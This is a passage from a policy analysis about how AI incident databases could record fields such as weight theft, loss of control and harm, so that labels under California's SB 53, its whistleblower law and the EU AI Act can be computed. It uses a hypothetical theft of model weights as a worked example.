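If a plaintiff argued in court that SB 53's deception clause covered the breach, the coder would add a line for a claim by others and leave the line for Cal OES unchanged. The database should keep both statements when they conflict, because a coder has no authority to decide between them.

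Each line also needs the date the company learned of the event and the date the authority received a report. Both will usually be unknown at first.

The closest published counterpart is the OECD's mandatory field about the submitter, which records whether that person represents a government, works for the developer, uses the system or was affected by it. But the answer applies to the whole report, so it doesn't show who made a particular legal claim.

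### A theft without injuries

Suppose Tessel has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has a model that exceeds California's computation threshold and counts as a model with systemic risk in the EU. In November 2026 an intruder copies its weights. He then uses the copy to break into the refrigeration controls of a warehouse in Rotterdam, directing each step himself. Food worth €40 million spoils, but nobody is hurt.

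A coder with full information would enter these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Setting | Storage |
| Instruction | Directed by an attacker |
| Control | Lost by the developer, because Tessel can't switch off the copy |
| Target of deception | None |
| Model weights | Copied out |
| Evidence of increased risk | None |
| Deaths and injuries | 0 |
| Property damage | €40 million |

The same values produce different labels, depending on what each definition requires.

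| Condition | True here? | SB 53, reporting | SB 53, whistleblowers | EU Act, harm to property | EU Code, cybersecurity breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Yes | Required | Required, but any foundation model will do | Required | Required |
| Weights copied without permission | Yes | Required | Required | Irrelevant | Required |
| Death or bodily injury | No | Required | Sufficient | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
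| Damage to property | Yes | Irrelevant | Sufficient | Required, and must be serious | Irrelevant |
| **Label** | | **No** | **Yes** | **Probably** | **Yes** |

The incident meets none of the four clauses of the reporting definition in California's SB 53. The weights and loss-of-control clauses both require an injury, and there was none. The deception clause does not apply because the model did not deceive Tessel. The remaining clause does not apply because the damage was far below $1 billion and a human supervised the attack throughout.

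The whistleblower definition in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* covers property damage resulting from the theft, so the event qualifies. But this definition doesn't create a duty to report. A database entry with only "critical safety incident: yes" would be correct under the Labor Code but wrong under the reporting law.

In the EU, the copied weights are enough for the event to qualify under the Code. It is less certain to qualify under the Act's own clause on property. The harm looks serious because the food is worthless, but Tessel could argue that no AI system had an incident or malfunctioned, since the model did what the thief asked.

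In a version of this case without the warehouse, the thief only copies the weights. The reporting label stays "no" and the Code's label stays "yes", but the whistleblower label becomes "unknown" because it depends on whether copying the weights is itself a loss of property. SB 53's reporting chapter defines property to include intangible property, but its whistleblower chapter doesn't define the word, and Tessel still has its own copy.

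Missing evidence often doesn't change the labels. If nobody outside Tessel knew how much computation it took to train the model, the reporting label would still be "no" because nobody was hurt, and the whistleblower label would still be "yes" because it covers any foundation model. If it emerged that the attack had trapped a warehouse worker and broken her wrist, the coder would change one number, and the reporting label would become "yes", provided the model was above the threshold.

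### Cost, accusations and new laws

Detailed coding takes a lot of work, and CSET stopped coding after nearly 300 incidents. A database that relies on volunteers could not simply add eight more fields to every entry.

The AIID could screen incidents first. One coder would check whether an incident involved death, injury, serious damage, an infringement of rights, an uninstructed action, deception by a model, or access to weights, and only those incidents would go to two coders for the full set of fields. If a quarter of the AIID's 362 incidents from 2025 passed the screening, and screening took two minutes and full coding 20 minutes per person, the year would take about 72 hours, compared with about 240 hours if two people coded every incident in full. These times are guesses that a pilot would need to check. The editors wouldn't have to do this themselves, because the AIID already displays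 classifications that other groups maintain. Incidents that were screened out would be marked "not examined" in the remaining fields, so that nobody read a blank as a "no".

A more serious objection is that readers may take a legal label as an accusation that a company broke the law. These laws require companies to report certain events, and an event can qualify without any wrongdoing. But a reader who sees "critical safety incident" beside "no report known" may conclude that the company hid something. The coder can't know whether it did, because reports are confidential.

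Three rules would reduce this risk:

1. The database never computes a "failed to report" label. Only an authority's finding can support that statement.
2. Each label names its basis, date and version of the law, and a coder's judgement always links to the values behind it.
3. If the company disputes a fact that decides the label, the coder records both accounts and marks the element "unknown" until better evidence appears.

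These rules make the labels less striking and probably less useful to campaigners. They don't remove the defamation risk, which varies by country, so a database's operators should take legal advice before publishing judgements about named companies.

ICH warns that marking information as "withheld" can itself breach confidentiality, because it shows that the information exists. If Cal OES entered "withheld" for a company's report, it would reveal that the company had filed one. For filings, "unknown" is the safer value unless the company or the authority has confirmed the filing.

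Changes in the law are the strongest reason to store elements. The California Legislature narrowed SB 53's definition shortly before passing it, and the state's report of November 2026 proposes to widen it again. If loss of control became reportable without an injury, a researcher could change one rule and recompute every label. The old labels would stay in the record beside the old version of the law to show how that version applied at the time.

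The version could be recorded as a short citation. Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a copy of Labor Code section 1107, gives the source as chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes, section 4. A later amendment would have a different citation, so a coder could see which labels needed recomputing.

For a similar reason, ICH keeps its lists of permitted codes separate from its main guide, which makes it easier to adapt a list without altering the technical standard (ICH, 2025). According to RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026), ICH published an updated guide package with code lists on 15 January 2026, partly to explain how the format fits a revised guideline on safety reporting. An AI database could likewise keep each law's rules in a separate file and leave its fields unchanged.

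A new law could depend on a fact that nobody recorded. If California defined loss of control by how long it lasted, for example, coders would have to return to the sources for every relevant incident. Recording the dates on which control was lost and regained would take little work now and would avoid that particular problem.
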